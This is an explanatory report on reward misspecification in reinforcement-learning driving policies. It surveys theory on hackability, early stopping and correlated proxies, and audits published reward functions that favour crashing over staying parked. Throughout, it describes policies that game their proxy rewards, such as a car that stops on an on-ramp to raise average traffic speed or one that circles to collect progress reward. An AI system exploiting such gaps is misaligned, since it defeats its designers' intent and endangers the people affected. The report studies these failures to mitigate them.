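# Goodhart-style proxy failure in learned driving policies

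## Driving rewards and the human standards they stand in for

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained a controller for a simulated car on a highway on-ramp and scored it on the average speed of the traffic. Larger versions of the controller learned to stop the car instead of merging. This raised the score because the cars already on the highway, which far outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to slow down to let it in, but the people in the stopped car could not get where they were going.

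Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. In autonomous driving, the program controls a car, usually a simulated one, and the score stands in for what people want from a driver, such as arriving on time, hitting nothing, obeying the law and keeping passengers comfortable. Nobody has fully specified what people want, so designers base the score on a shorter list of things they can measure. A program that optimizes this score hard enough can end up driving worse by the standards the score was meant to represent.

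### Learning to drive from a score

A policy is the learned rule that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment in their simulator of the same name, where the policy was a neural network. Its inputs were the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the car's speed, its distance from the goal, any collision damage and a command such as "turn left". Its output set the steering, throttle and brake.

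After every action the simulator sends back a number, the reward. The sum of the rewards over one drive is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return of a drive, and the score of a policy, as

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[G(\tau)].$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete drive, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $R$ the reward function. $J(\pi)$ is the average return that the policy $\pi$ earns over many drives, and training tries to increase that and nothing else. Roughly speaking, a learning algorithm alternates between two steps: it estimates how well the current policy scores from drives the policy has just made, then adjusts the policy so that it scores better. (Most algorithms also shrink rewards that arrive later, typically by 1% per step. The arithmetic below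 ignores this except where it matters.)

An untrained policy crashes often, which is a good reason to train it in simulation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran ten copies of their learner in parallel for 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving. Each drive ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time.

Four simulators come up repeatedly in research on driving rewards:

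- CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator of streets, weather, traffic and pedestrians that also produces the images a car's cameras would record.
- Flow, which Pan and colleagues used, models streams of traffic on road networks, with a standard formula for human driving behind every car that the policy does not control.
- nuPlan, from the company Motional, tests driving plans on scenes from recorded city driving.
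- Waymax, from the robotaxi company Waymo, starts from scenes in Waymo's recordings and represents road users as moving boxes, with no camera images.

nuPlan and Waymax can both run in log replay, where the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does.

### What goes into a driving reward

A typical driving reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_t = w_1(\text{progress}) - w_2(\text{collision}) - w_3(\text{distance from lane centre}) - w_4(\text{jerk}).$$

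*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, serves as a measure of discomfort. Most of the designers it reviewed added the terms up, and others tuned a weight for each by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA and found that the most common reward components included penalties for collisions, terms for keeping a target speed and penalties for drifting from the lane centre.

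The weights work as exchange rates. The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used makes this easy to see:

$$r_t = \Delta p + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o).$$

Here $\Delta$ marks the change since the previous step, $p$ is the progress towards the goal in metres, $v$ is the speed in km/h, $c$ is the collision damage so far, and $s$ and $o$ are the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. (This $s$ is unrelated to the situation $s_t$ above.) Each metre of progress adds one point. Moving the whole car into the path of oncoming traffic subtracts two points, so two metres of progress offset it.

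Knox and colleagues divide the terms in lists like these into two kinds. Some measure outcomes that somebody cares about, such as a collision or arrival at the destination. Others reward behaviour that usually goes with good outcomes but that passengers don't seek for its own sake, such as staying near the lane centre, keeping out of the opposite lane and steering straight. Adding rewards of the second kind is called reward shaping. Designers understandably do this because most of the value of a drive comes at its end, which gives a policy early in training very little to learn from along the way.

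The distinction between what people want and the proxies for it matters under strong optimisation. If people want both to save fuel and to avoid collisions, and the reward weights these correctly, a policy that trades a little of one for more of the other improves the drive as a whole. Lane-centring is only a proxy, so a policy that trades safety for better lane-centring makes the drive worse, even though its score may rise.

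It is not always clear whether a reward term measures an outcome or only gives a hint about how to drive. A reward for keeping to the right-hand lane is only a hint in most places, but some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing, and there it measures compliance with the law. Comfort terms are also hard to classify, because the outcome is how passengers feel, and jerk is only a measurement that tends to go with it. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a penalty for hard braking, which two of the papers in their review use, can conflict with safety.

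Even a reward term that seems to measure an outcome directly can measure it poorly. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the fraction of the route completed, and compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both services earn the same average reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

### Goodhart's law

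The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone optimises a measure, it can track the thing it stands for well. Ordinary drivers who keep to their lane, for example, probably do crash less. But a learning algorithm searches for whatever raises the measure, and some of what it finds will be behaviour that no ordinary driver has shown, for which there is no reason to expect the correlation to hold.

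The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the objective that the designers or the public care about. Proxy failure occurs when further optimisation of the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The two rewards often rise together at first. For example, a policy that cannot move improves on both when a progress term in the proxy reward leads it to go forward.

Reward hacking is when a policy exploits a gap in the proxy reward to score well through behaviour the designers did not want. In the classic case, an agent drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed score, but it is the usual one. Unlike proxy failure, which is a trend, reward hacking is a behaviour, so a policy could exploit a small gap while its driving as a whole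 was still improving.

CARLA's formula has a gap of this kind. The sidewalk term depends on changes in overlap, so a car loses two points when it mounts the sidewalk, loses nothing more however long it drives there, and regains the two points when it returns to the road. Without discounting, the net penalty is zero. With discounting of 1% per step, which Knox and colleagues report as the first author's best guess for the experiment, ten seconds on the sidewalk would reduce the regained points to about 0.7, for a net loss of 1.3. The car gains that much from a little over a metre of progress.

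### Four human standards

Researchers use four human driving standards to judge whether a policy drives badly, and each is itself an incomplete description of good driving.

Recorded driving is the most direct proxy for human standards. Developers measure how closely a policy matches logs of people driving. The result depends on who drove and what instructions they had. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, recorded a human driver in CARLA who stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy that copied this driver perfectly would closely resemble a human driver and still run red lights. The recorded driver may also not be a person. An automated driver with access to hidden simulator information supplied 80% of the demonstrations that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used to train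 a policy by imitation.

Crash rates measure the results of driving rather than its style. Because crashes are rare, estimating these rates takes an enormous amount of driving, and human crash rates vary with age and sobriety. Among US drivers, Knox and colleagues take 50- to 60-year-olds as the group that travels the longest distance between police-reported crashes, and 16- and 17-year-olds as the group that travels the shortest. They add a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, based on a 37-fold increase in risk. Because US law lets sober teenagers drive but forbids drunk driving, they treat the two teenage figures as very rough bounds on the risk that US society accepts.

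Raters' preferences come from people who judge drives or planned paths. People are bad at scoring a drive consistently but can often easily say which of two drives was better, so comparisons are useful for checking a reward. Preferences also reflect things that never show up in crash statistics, such as the fear a passenger may feel when the driver brakes late, even if the driver had seen the obstacle all along. Passenger surveys are also imperfect, since self-reports are biased and a questionnaire after every ride would be a nuisance.

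The law is hard to turn into a number, even though it looks like the firmest standard. Its penalties include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, with no obvious conversion between them, and its rules vary by region.

These standards can conflict in a single situation. On a road with a 50 km/h limit where everyone drives at 55, a policy that matches recorded driving would do 55, while one that obeys the law would do 50. Raters may well split between keeping up with traffic and staying legal. Crash rates do not settle what one car should do on one stretch of road, because they are only meaningful over a very large number of kilometres. Training that moves a policy from 55 to 50 makes it more lawful but less like the recorded drivers, so whether the policy has improved depends on the standard.

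The usual reward functions do not resolve the conflict either. Abouelazm and colleagues found no publication that strictly enforced speed limits. Those that dealt with speeding scaled the penalty with the excess speed, so a policy can still accept a small violation in exchange for faster progress if the reward weights make that worthwhile.

### Two problems that look like proxy failure

A learned policy can drive badly for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law. It may not have learned to maximise its reward, or it may have met situations that were absent from training. The early CARLA results include both kinds of failure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning policy with one that imitated demonstrations and with a conventional pipeline of perception, planning and control modules. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached a goal anywhere in town, with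 no other traffic.

| Method | Training town and weather | New weather | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 80 | 94 | 24 |
| Imitation | 86 | 84 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14 | 2 | 3 |

The 14% in the bottom row is almost certainly due to weak optimisation. The car earned reward for every metre it moved towards the goal, so a policy that failed to arrive on 86% of its drives was missing much of the available reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give several likely reasons. Reinforcement learning is brittle and usually needs an extensive search over its settings, which was impractical in a realistic simulator. Training also lasted only ten million steps, when hundreds of millions are common, although the same algorithm did well in a simulated maze with that many.

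The last column shows that all three methods lost at least half of their success rate in a town they had not trained in. Two of the three had no reward to exploit, so the reward cannot explain their drop. The paper attributes the drop to training that covered several kinds of weather but only one town, with its own textures and 3D models. New weather barely reduced the success rates of the pipeline and the imitator.

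The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training should help a policy that has not learned to maximise its reward, and training on more varied roads should help one that drives badly in a new town. Under proxy failure, more training makes the driving worse, even on the roads the policy trained on.

To tell how much of a policy's bad driving came from poor learning and how much from the reward, one needs to know how the policy scored on its own reward. Researchers often leave this out. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards and found that only three reported this score, called the return. The others used different measures of performance.

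In CARLA's training town, on drives with other traffic, the reinforcement-learning policy covered only 0.75 km between sidewalk infractions, against 12.9 km for the imitator and 18.3 km for the pipeline. Someone who had noticed the refund in CARLA's sidewalk penalty might call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether the drive as it happened earns a higher return than the same drive altered just enough to remove the bad behaviour. Under CARLA's formula, the two returns would be about equal unless the sidewalk happened to be a shortcut. The formula gave the car almost no reason to keep off the sidewalk, but no particular reason to drive onto it either. The policy still failed on most of its drives, so it probably ended up on the sidewalk because it had not learned to steer.

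## Theory of when a better score means worse driving

The CARLA policy described above never learned to collect much of its reward, so its driving reveals little about how a policy that had learned to do so would drive. In theory, one can avoid this problem by defining a proxy reward and a true reward, assuming that training raises the proxy return, and working out when the true return falls.

Theories of when a better score means worse driving differ mainly in what they assume about the proxy. Some assume nothing, some limit how far its direction can differ from the true reward's, and some assume only that the two rewards are correlated during normal driving. Assumptions make guarantees possible, but they are hard to check for a real car.

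All of the results use the same piece of bookkeeping. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a), \qquad J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. In the second formula, the average return is a weighted sum of occupancies, so it is linear in occupancy. If a reward function subtracts 10 points for every second of tailgating, a policy that averages six such seconds per drive loses an average of 60 points per drive (ignoring discounting), whether it tailgates a little on every drive or a lot on one drive in ten. Most of what follows depends on this linearity.

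### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy reward $R_1$ and a true reward $R_0$ hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_0(\pi)>J_0(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

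Two kinds of proxy pass this test but are of no practical use. One gives every policy the same return, which makes it trivially unhackable but useless for training. The other ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, but a designer who could write it down would not need a proxy. The interesting question is whether any proxy between these two extremes also passes.

At first, it seems that a designer can safely leave some things out of a proxy. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner values the second result more. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner. Roughly speaking,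 a designer can leave things out as long as their combined value is no greater than the value of any one thing that stays in.

That result would be reassuring for driving rewards, which leave out a great deal, but it depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy is no longer safe. A robot that cleans the attic on half of its days scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen (an average of 0.5 against 0) but does less for the owner (0.5 against 1).

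The same problem arises for any task, because a proxy can avoid all conflict with the true reward only by being equivalent to it. Suppose a driving proxy and the true reward never conflict. Some policy must then be the best under both rewards and some policy the worst under both, since a disagreement about either would be a conflict. If a weighted coin toss before each drive decides which of these two policies drives, changing the coin's bias can produce any return between the two extremes. Suppose a policy that tailgates has the same proxy return as a coin that picks the best policy 80% of the time, but the same true return as a 40% coin. A 60% coin then scores lower than the tailgating policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, which is a conflict. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

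The coin-toss argument applies only to policies that can remember the result for the whole drive. For policies that react only to the current situation, Skalse and colleagues use linearity instead. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. A set of policies contains such a step if it has volume, meaning that one can adjust the behaviour slightly in every direction. On any such set, an unhackable pair of rewards either ranks the policies identically or includes a reward that ranks them all equal.

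Considering only competent drivers doesn't help, because the policies within a fixed margin of the best possible return still form a set with volume. So do the policies that nearly always choose one particular action in each situation.

Finite lists of policies are the exception. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually rotating the true reward towards one that conflicts with it produces such a proxy at the point where the first pair of policies ties, just before their order reverses, because a tie doesn't contradict the true ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to a list of two policies, the trained one and a trusted reference. Unhackability then means only that neither policy beats the other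 on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward.

A company choosing between five finished policies has a finite set of options. Training is closer to choosing from a continuous range of policies, because the weights of a neural network vary continuously.

A driving policy will not necessarily hack a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every reversal, including small and harmless ones. Presumably some policies with a very low proxy return and a very high true return would never be found by training, yet each of them makes the pair hackable. Their result does rule out proving safety from the reward function alone. A proof also needs assumptions about which policies training can reach or how hard it optimises.

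### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path that training takes. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. If there are finitely many situations and actions, these points fill a polytope (a many-sided solid), and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

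The angle $\theta$ between the two arrows measures how badly the proxy misrepresents the true reward. A car cannot reach a junction without driving along a road that leads to it, so some changes in occupancy are impossible. Any part of an arrow that represents an impossible change has to be removed before measuring the angle. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank every policy identically.

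Training on the proxy then goes roughly like this:

1. The policy starts somewhere inside the solid, and training moves it in the direction of the proxy arrow. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true return.
2. The policy reaches a wall, beyond which no policy exists. Training can no longer follow the proxy arrow exactly, so it turns and slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy return fastest.
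3. The new direction may point away from the true reward, in which case the true return begins to fall. This can happen only if $\theta$ is larger than the angle between the proxy arrow and the perpendicular to the wall.
4. Training runs into more walls and turns again at each of them. The angle in step 3 shrinks along the way, so a decline becomes more likely the longer training continues.

A clumsy driving policy lies inside the solid. It can go faster and have fewer near misses at the same time by steering better, and training on almost any sensible reward will teach it to do so. Once no such improvements remain, driving faster makes the policy less safe, and the weights in the reward function determine how much safety it gives up for speed.

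The decline isn't inevitable, because moving along the wall may increase both rewards. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the decline occurs in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a walk beside a cliff and worlds with random transitions. They drew pairs of rewards at random, blended each pair to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of 30,400 trials, the true return rose and then fell.

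I would not carry that percentage over to cars.

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and a commenter on the team's Alignment Forum post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, called random selection "an extremely dubious assumption". This could bias the figure in either direction. A sensible designer should end up with a smaller angle, but a road has far more constraints than a 14-by-14 grid.

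### A toy driver

This example is original to this report, and its numbers don't describe a real car. Suppose only two things about a policy matter, its progress $p$ and its number of near misses $m$. Progress of $p$ requires at least $p^2$ near misses, so doubling progress quadruples the minimum. A careless policy can have more. The true reward is $p-m$, but the designer underestimates how bad near misses are and writes the proxy $p-0.2m$.

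A policy that wastes nothing has exactly $p^2$ near misses:

| Progress $p$ | Near misses | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parked) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | −3.75 |

The true reward peaks at $p=0.5$, and the proxy peaks at $p=2.5$. Between those two points, training that raises the proxy score makes the driving worse. The policy with the highest possible proxy score has a lower true reward than a parked car.

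In this two-dimensional space the true reward is the arrow $(1,-1)$ and the proxy is $(1,-0.2)$. The angle between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{1\times 1+(-1)\times(-0.2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1.04}}\approx 0.832,$$

so $\theta$ is about 33.7 degrees. The designer included both of the things that matter, with the right signs, and got one weight wrong.

### Stopping early

If somebody knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop training before the true reward has a chance to fall. Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

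$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance that the policy moves. On the right, $MR_1$ is the proxy arrow without the part that no policy can act on, and the bars denote length. If the policy moves at an angle $\alpha$ to the proxy arrow, the gain per unit of distance is $\cos\alpha$ times the arrow's length. The true reward may lie up to $\theta$ beyond the proxy arrow, which would put it at an angle of up to $\alpha+\theta$ from the policy's direction. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\alpha<\sin\theta$, the move may reduce the true return.

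For the toy driver, the right side is $0.555\times1.02$, or about 0.566. Training starts with the parked car and raises $p$ in steps of 0.1 along the curve of minimum near misses. The step from 0.4 to 0.5 gains 0.610 per unit of distance, which is more than 0.566. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 would gain only 0.525, so the rule stops training at $p=0.5$, the true optimum.

The pseudocode printed alongside the corollary has the rule's inequality backwards, so the corollary is the version to use. The loop keeps training while the gain is *below* the threshold, which would leave the toy car parked. The corollary also contains a smaller error, since it sets the length of the possible true rewards equal to the angle $\theta$. Any fixed length works, because the stopping point does not depend on it.

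The rule lands exactly on the optimum here because the example supplies the exact angle and has only two dimensions. With a wrong angle it does worse:

- If the designer assumes 45 degrees, training stops at $p=0.33$, where the true reward is 0.22. This is a little too cautious.
- If the designer assumes 10 degrees, training continues to $p=1.28$, where the true reward is −0.36. The parked car was better.

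With more dimensions, the rule usually gives up some true reward even when the angle is correct. It stops as soon as any true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy might fall, although most of the others would still be rising. In Karwowski and colleagues' trials, the rule prevented every decline but lost a lot of true reward on average, from about 10% in the worlds with random transitions to about 44% in the cliff world. They recommend it when avoiding the decline matters much more than performing well. It also requires estimates of the occupancies, which are hard to compute and noisy in a large world.

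Another commenter on the post objected to the whole setup. The commenter argued that optimising a proxy that is close to the true reward everywhere gives a nearly optimal result, so the cases people worry about must be those where the proxy works in familiar situations and fails completely in others. The commenter's example was the British bounty on dead snakes, which stopped tracking what the British wanted once people began to farm snakes. This seems right for driving, where average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow until a car parks on the on-ramp. The geometry still applies to such a proxy, but a designer has little reason to trust any particular limit on the angle, since the angle depends partly on situations nobody anticipated.

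### Proxies that work for ordinary driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition around this kind of failure. Designers, they argue, picture some typical behaviour and choose a reward that makes sense for it. So they start from a base policy $\pi_b$, a trusted reference driver, and require only that the two rewards correlate over the situations and actions that this driver encounters:

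$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_b}\!\left[\frac{R_1-J_1(\pi_b)}{\sigma_1}\cdot\frac{R_0-J_0(\pi_b)}{\sigma_0}\right]>0.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and the occupancies are rescaled to sum to one. The rewards can differ by any amount where the base policy rarely or never goes. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

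This standard is less strict than both Skalse and colleagues' and the one for proxy failure. Suppose the toy driver's base policy makes progress of 0.2, for a true reward of 0.16. A trained policy at $p=0.7$ is past the peak, so further training makes it worse, but its true reward of 0.21 is still higher than the base policy's. It counts as hacking only once its true reward falls below 0.16.

The definition leads to a guarantee. For any policy that stays within the situations and actions that the base policy sometimes visits,

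$$\frac{J_0(\pi)-J_0(\pi_b)}{\sigma_0}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_b)}{\sigma_1}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_b}-1\right].$$

The left side is the improvement in true return, which nobody can observe. The right side is the improvement in proxy return minus a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy. This difference is measured by $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), which grows very quickly when a policy spends much more time in rare situations than the base policy does. If $r=0.8$ and a kind of situation fills 1% of the base policy's time, a new policy that spends 2% of its time there, and otherwise drives as before, has a penalty of about 0.06 standard deviations. If it spends half its time there, the penalty is almost three standard deviations, and its proxy return has to improve by more than that before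 the formula guarantees any improvement in true return.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is closely connected to early stopping. A correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine of that angle. The bound therefore turns positive when the proxy gain per unit of departure exceeds this sine, which is the same test that Karwowski and colleagues apply at each step. The two differ in how they measure distance. Laidlaw and colleagues measure it from a trusted driver, and rare situations increase it.

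Laidlaw and colleagues subtract the penalty from the proxy return during training. They estimate the penalty with a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and in their traffic simulator the resulting policies beat the base policy on the true reward. They show that penalising differences in the actions chosen at each moment, the usual practice with language models, is not enough in general. Small differences add up on a long drive. A policy that constantly presses the accelerator very slightly harder than the base policy soon reaches speeds the base policy never reaches.

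The condition about staying within familiar situations is important because the proxy's correlation with the true reward puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be in situations the base policy never reaches. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, where they train policies against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is tighter than the original but turns positive at exactly the same point. They also found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered some of these unfamiliar situations, because the second network had not trained long enough to flag them. Longer training reduced the problem.

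The penalty can also block improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in simple gridworlds: a safe one, one that hacks the reward, and one trained on the true reward. To be useful, the penalty must be heavy enough that the hacking policy scores below the true-reward policy, but light enough that the true-reward policy still beats the safe one. In many cases no weight achieved both. The same problem may arise in driving, since an excellent driving policy may differ from the base policy as much as a reward-hacking one does.

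### What the theory cannot supply for driving

Every guarantee above needs a number relating the proxy to the true reward, and nobody has that number for driving. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that the angle could be estimated if the true reward could be evaluated at some expense, such as by expert judgement. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic. At that value $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.95, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if almost all of the policy's departure from the base policy goes into raising the proxy. Liu and colleagues also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice.

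Measuring $r$ on ordinary driving can also miss crashes. A natural base policy for a car would imitate recorded human drivers, but good drivers hardly ever crash. If a sample of their driving contains no crashes, $r$ doesn't depend on how either reward scores a crash, so it could be close to 1 even if the proxy gets the most important weight, the one on crashes, badly wrong.

Driving also may not have a single true reward. Recorded driving, crash rates, raters' preferences and the law can conflict, and each would have its own angle to the proxy. Suppose one standard in the toy example weights near misses at 1 and another at 0.5. The best progress is 0.5 under the stricter standard and 1 under the laxer one. Between those two points, more training makes the driving worse by the stricter standard and better by the laxer one, and no stopping rule can determine which standard to use.

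Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues that rewards based only on the current situation and action cannot produce every possible ranking of policies. Some of the rankings they cannot produce are sensible. For example, on an unmarked lane with two blind bends that every car passes, keeping left at both bends is fine and so is keeping right at both, but switching sides between them is dangerous. The rewards for "left, left" and "right, right" add up to the same total as the rewards for "left, right" and "right, left", because both totals include left and right once at each bend. So no reward function can score both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones unless the description of the situation includes which side the car took before.

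## Audits of published reward functions

An auditor can find faults in a published driving reward function by taking a few drives that almost everyone would rank in the same order, such as a completed trip and a crash, and calculating the return the function gives each. This requires only the formula and some arithmetic, without training, a simulator, or the number that the theoretical guarantees depend on.

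In 2021, Knox and colleagues audited published reward functions for driving. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers. They then applied eight checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first four means that a reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

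### Hints mixed with outcomes

The first check is for unsafe reward shaping, meaning rewards for how to drive that could change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, thought two more were debatable and cleared the remaining four. The shaped rewards included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the turn signal on. Such rewards can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

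Some kinds of shaping are provably harmless. Knox and colleagues recommend methods that leave the set of best policies unchanged, and cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, whose method pays for changes in a quantity rather than for the quantity itself:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here $\Phi$ is any score the designer chooses for a situation, such as closeness to the lane centre, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a full drive, the extra rewards cancel except for the score of the starting situation, provided the final situation scores zero. No policy can change where it starts, so the shaping cannot alter which policy is best.

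The sidewalk and opposite-lane terms in CARLA's reward come close to this form, which is why a car regains its two points when it returns to the road. This is useful if the sidewalk penalty is only a hint to the policy, but if people care about keeping off the sidewalk for its own sake, the reward barely accounts for it. Shaping of this form can help a policy learn, but it can't make up for an outcome that the designer left out of the reward.

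Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, which adds hints to the true reward. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or offered any guarantee that the hints were safe. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and only one, on a racing game, discussed a drawback. Its cars didn't take the best line around the track, partly because they were rewarded for staying in the middle. Shaping can also limit how well a policy eventually drives while helping it learn faster, which makes the harm harder to notice.

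### A crash halfway or a parked car

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that anyone with a stake in the outcome would choose the parked car over a certain collision.

They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, collisions appeared impossible). Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for the racing game, which they say should not be held to the safety standards of real roads.

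CARLA's reward is one of the seven. On a 1 km route, the crashing car earns 500 points for progress and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, and loses 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane when it crashes. Knox and colleagues assume that collision damage ranges from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points. The crashing car's total is 501, and a parked car gets 0. The assumed damage scale hardly matters, because a wreck would have to count as about 25 million units of damage to make the two totals equal.

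The reward in another paper, *CIRL*, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h as points ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car regains the 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. The drive that crashes halfway still ends with 16,900 points.

These sums ignore discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as an aid to learning rather than as part of what the designers wanted.

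### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

A reward can pass the second check and still be far too lenient, because real driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing. The third check asks how good the odds must be before the reward favours setting out. Let $p$ be the probability of completing the trip, with a crash halfway as the only alternative. Driving and staying parked have equal value when

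$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{completed})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

which gives

$$p=\frac{G(\text{parked})-G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{completed})-G(\text{crash})}.$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 10 for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. A completed trip scores 10 points, a crash halfway scores $5-10=-5$, and a parked car scores 0. Driving therefore breaks even with staying parked when the probability of completing the trip is $5/15$, or one third. At that probability, three typical trips cover $10+5+5=20$ km with two crashes, or one crash every 10 km. Under this reward, any policy that crashes even slightly less often scores higher than a parked car.

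For a trip of length $L$, the general formula for the break-even distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L.$$

When a parked car gets nothing and the reward gives $a$ points per kilometre and subtracts $C$ for a crash, the break-even distance reduces to $C/a$. This check is more informative than the second one because it doesn't depend on the length of the trip. The example reward passes the second check on a 10 km trip but fails it on a 30 km trip, where the crashing car collects 15 points before losing 10. The break-even distance is 10 km in both cases.

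Only two of the nine rewards had passed the second check, and both did badly on this one. The stricter of the two is from LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds. This reward subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, a little more for each acceleration, and $1000(v^2+0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. An average successful drive covers 40 m in 29.6 seconds and scores about −31. A car that stays parked until the two-minute time limit scores −120, about 89 points less. A crash halfway through the trip at average speed scores about −2,342, which is 2,222 points worse than staying parked. It therefore takes about 25 successful trips to offset one crash, or one crash per 1.02 km, counting the 20 m driven before the crash.

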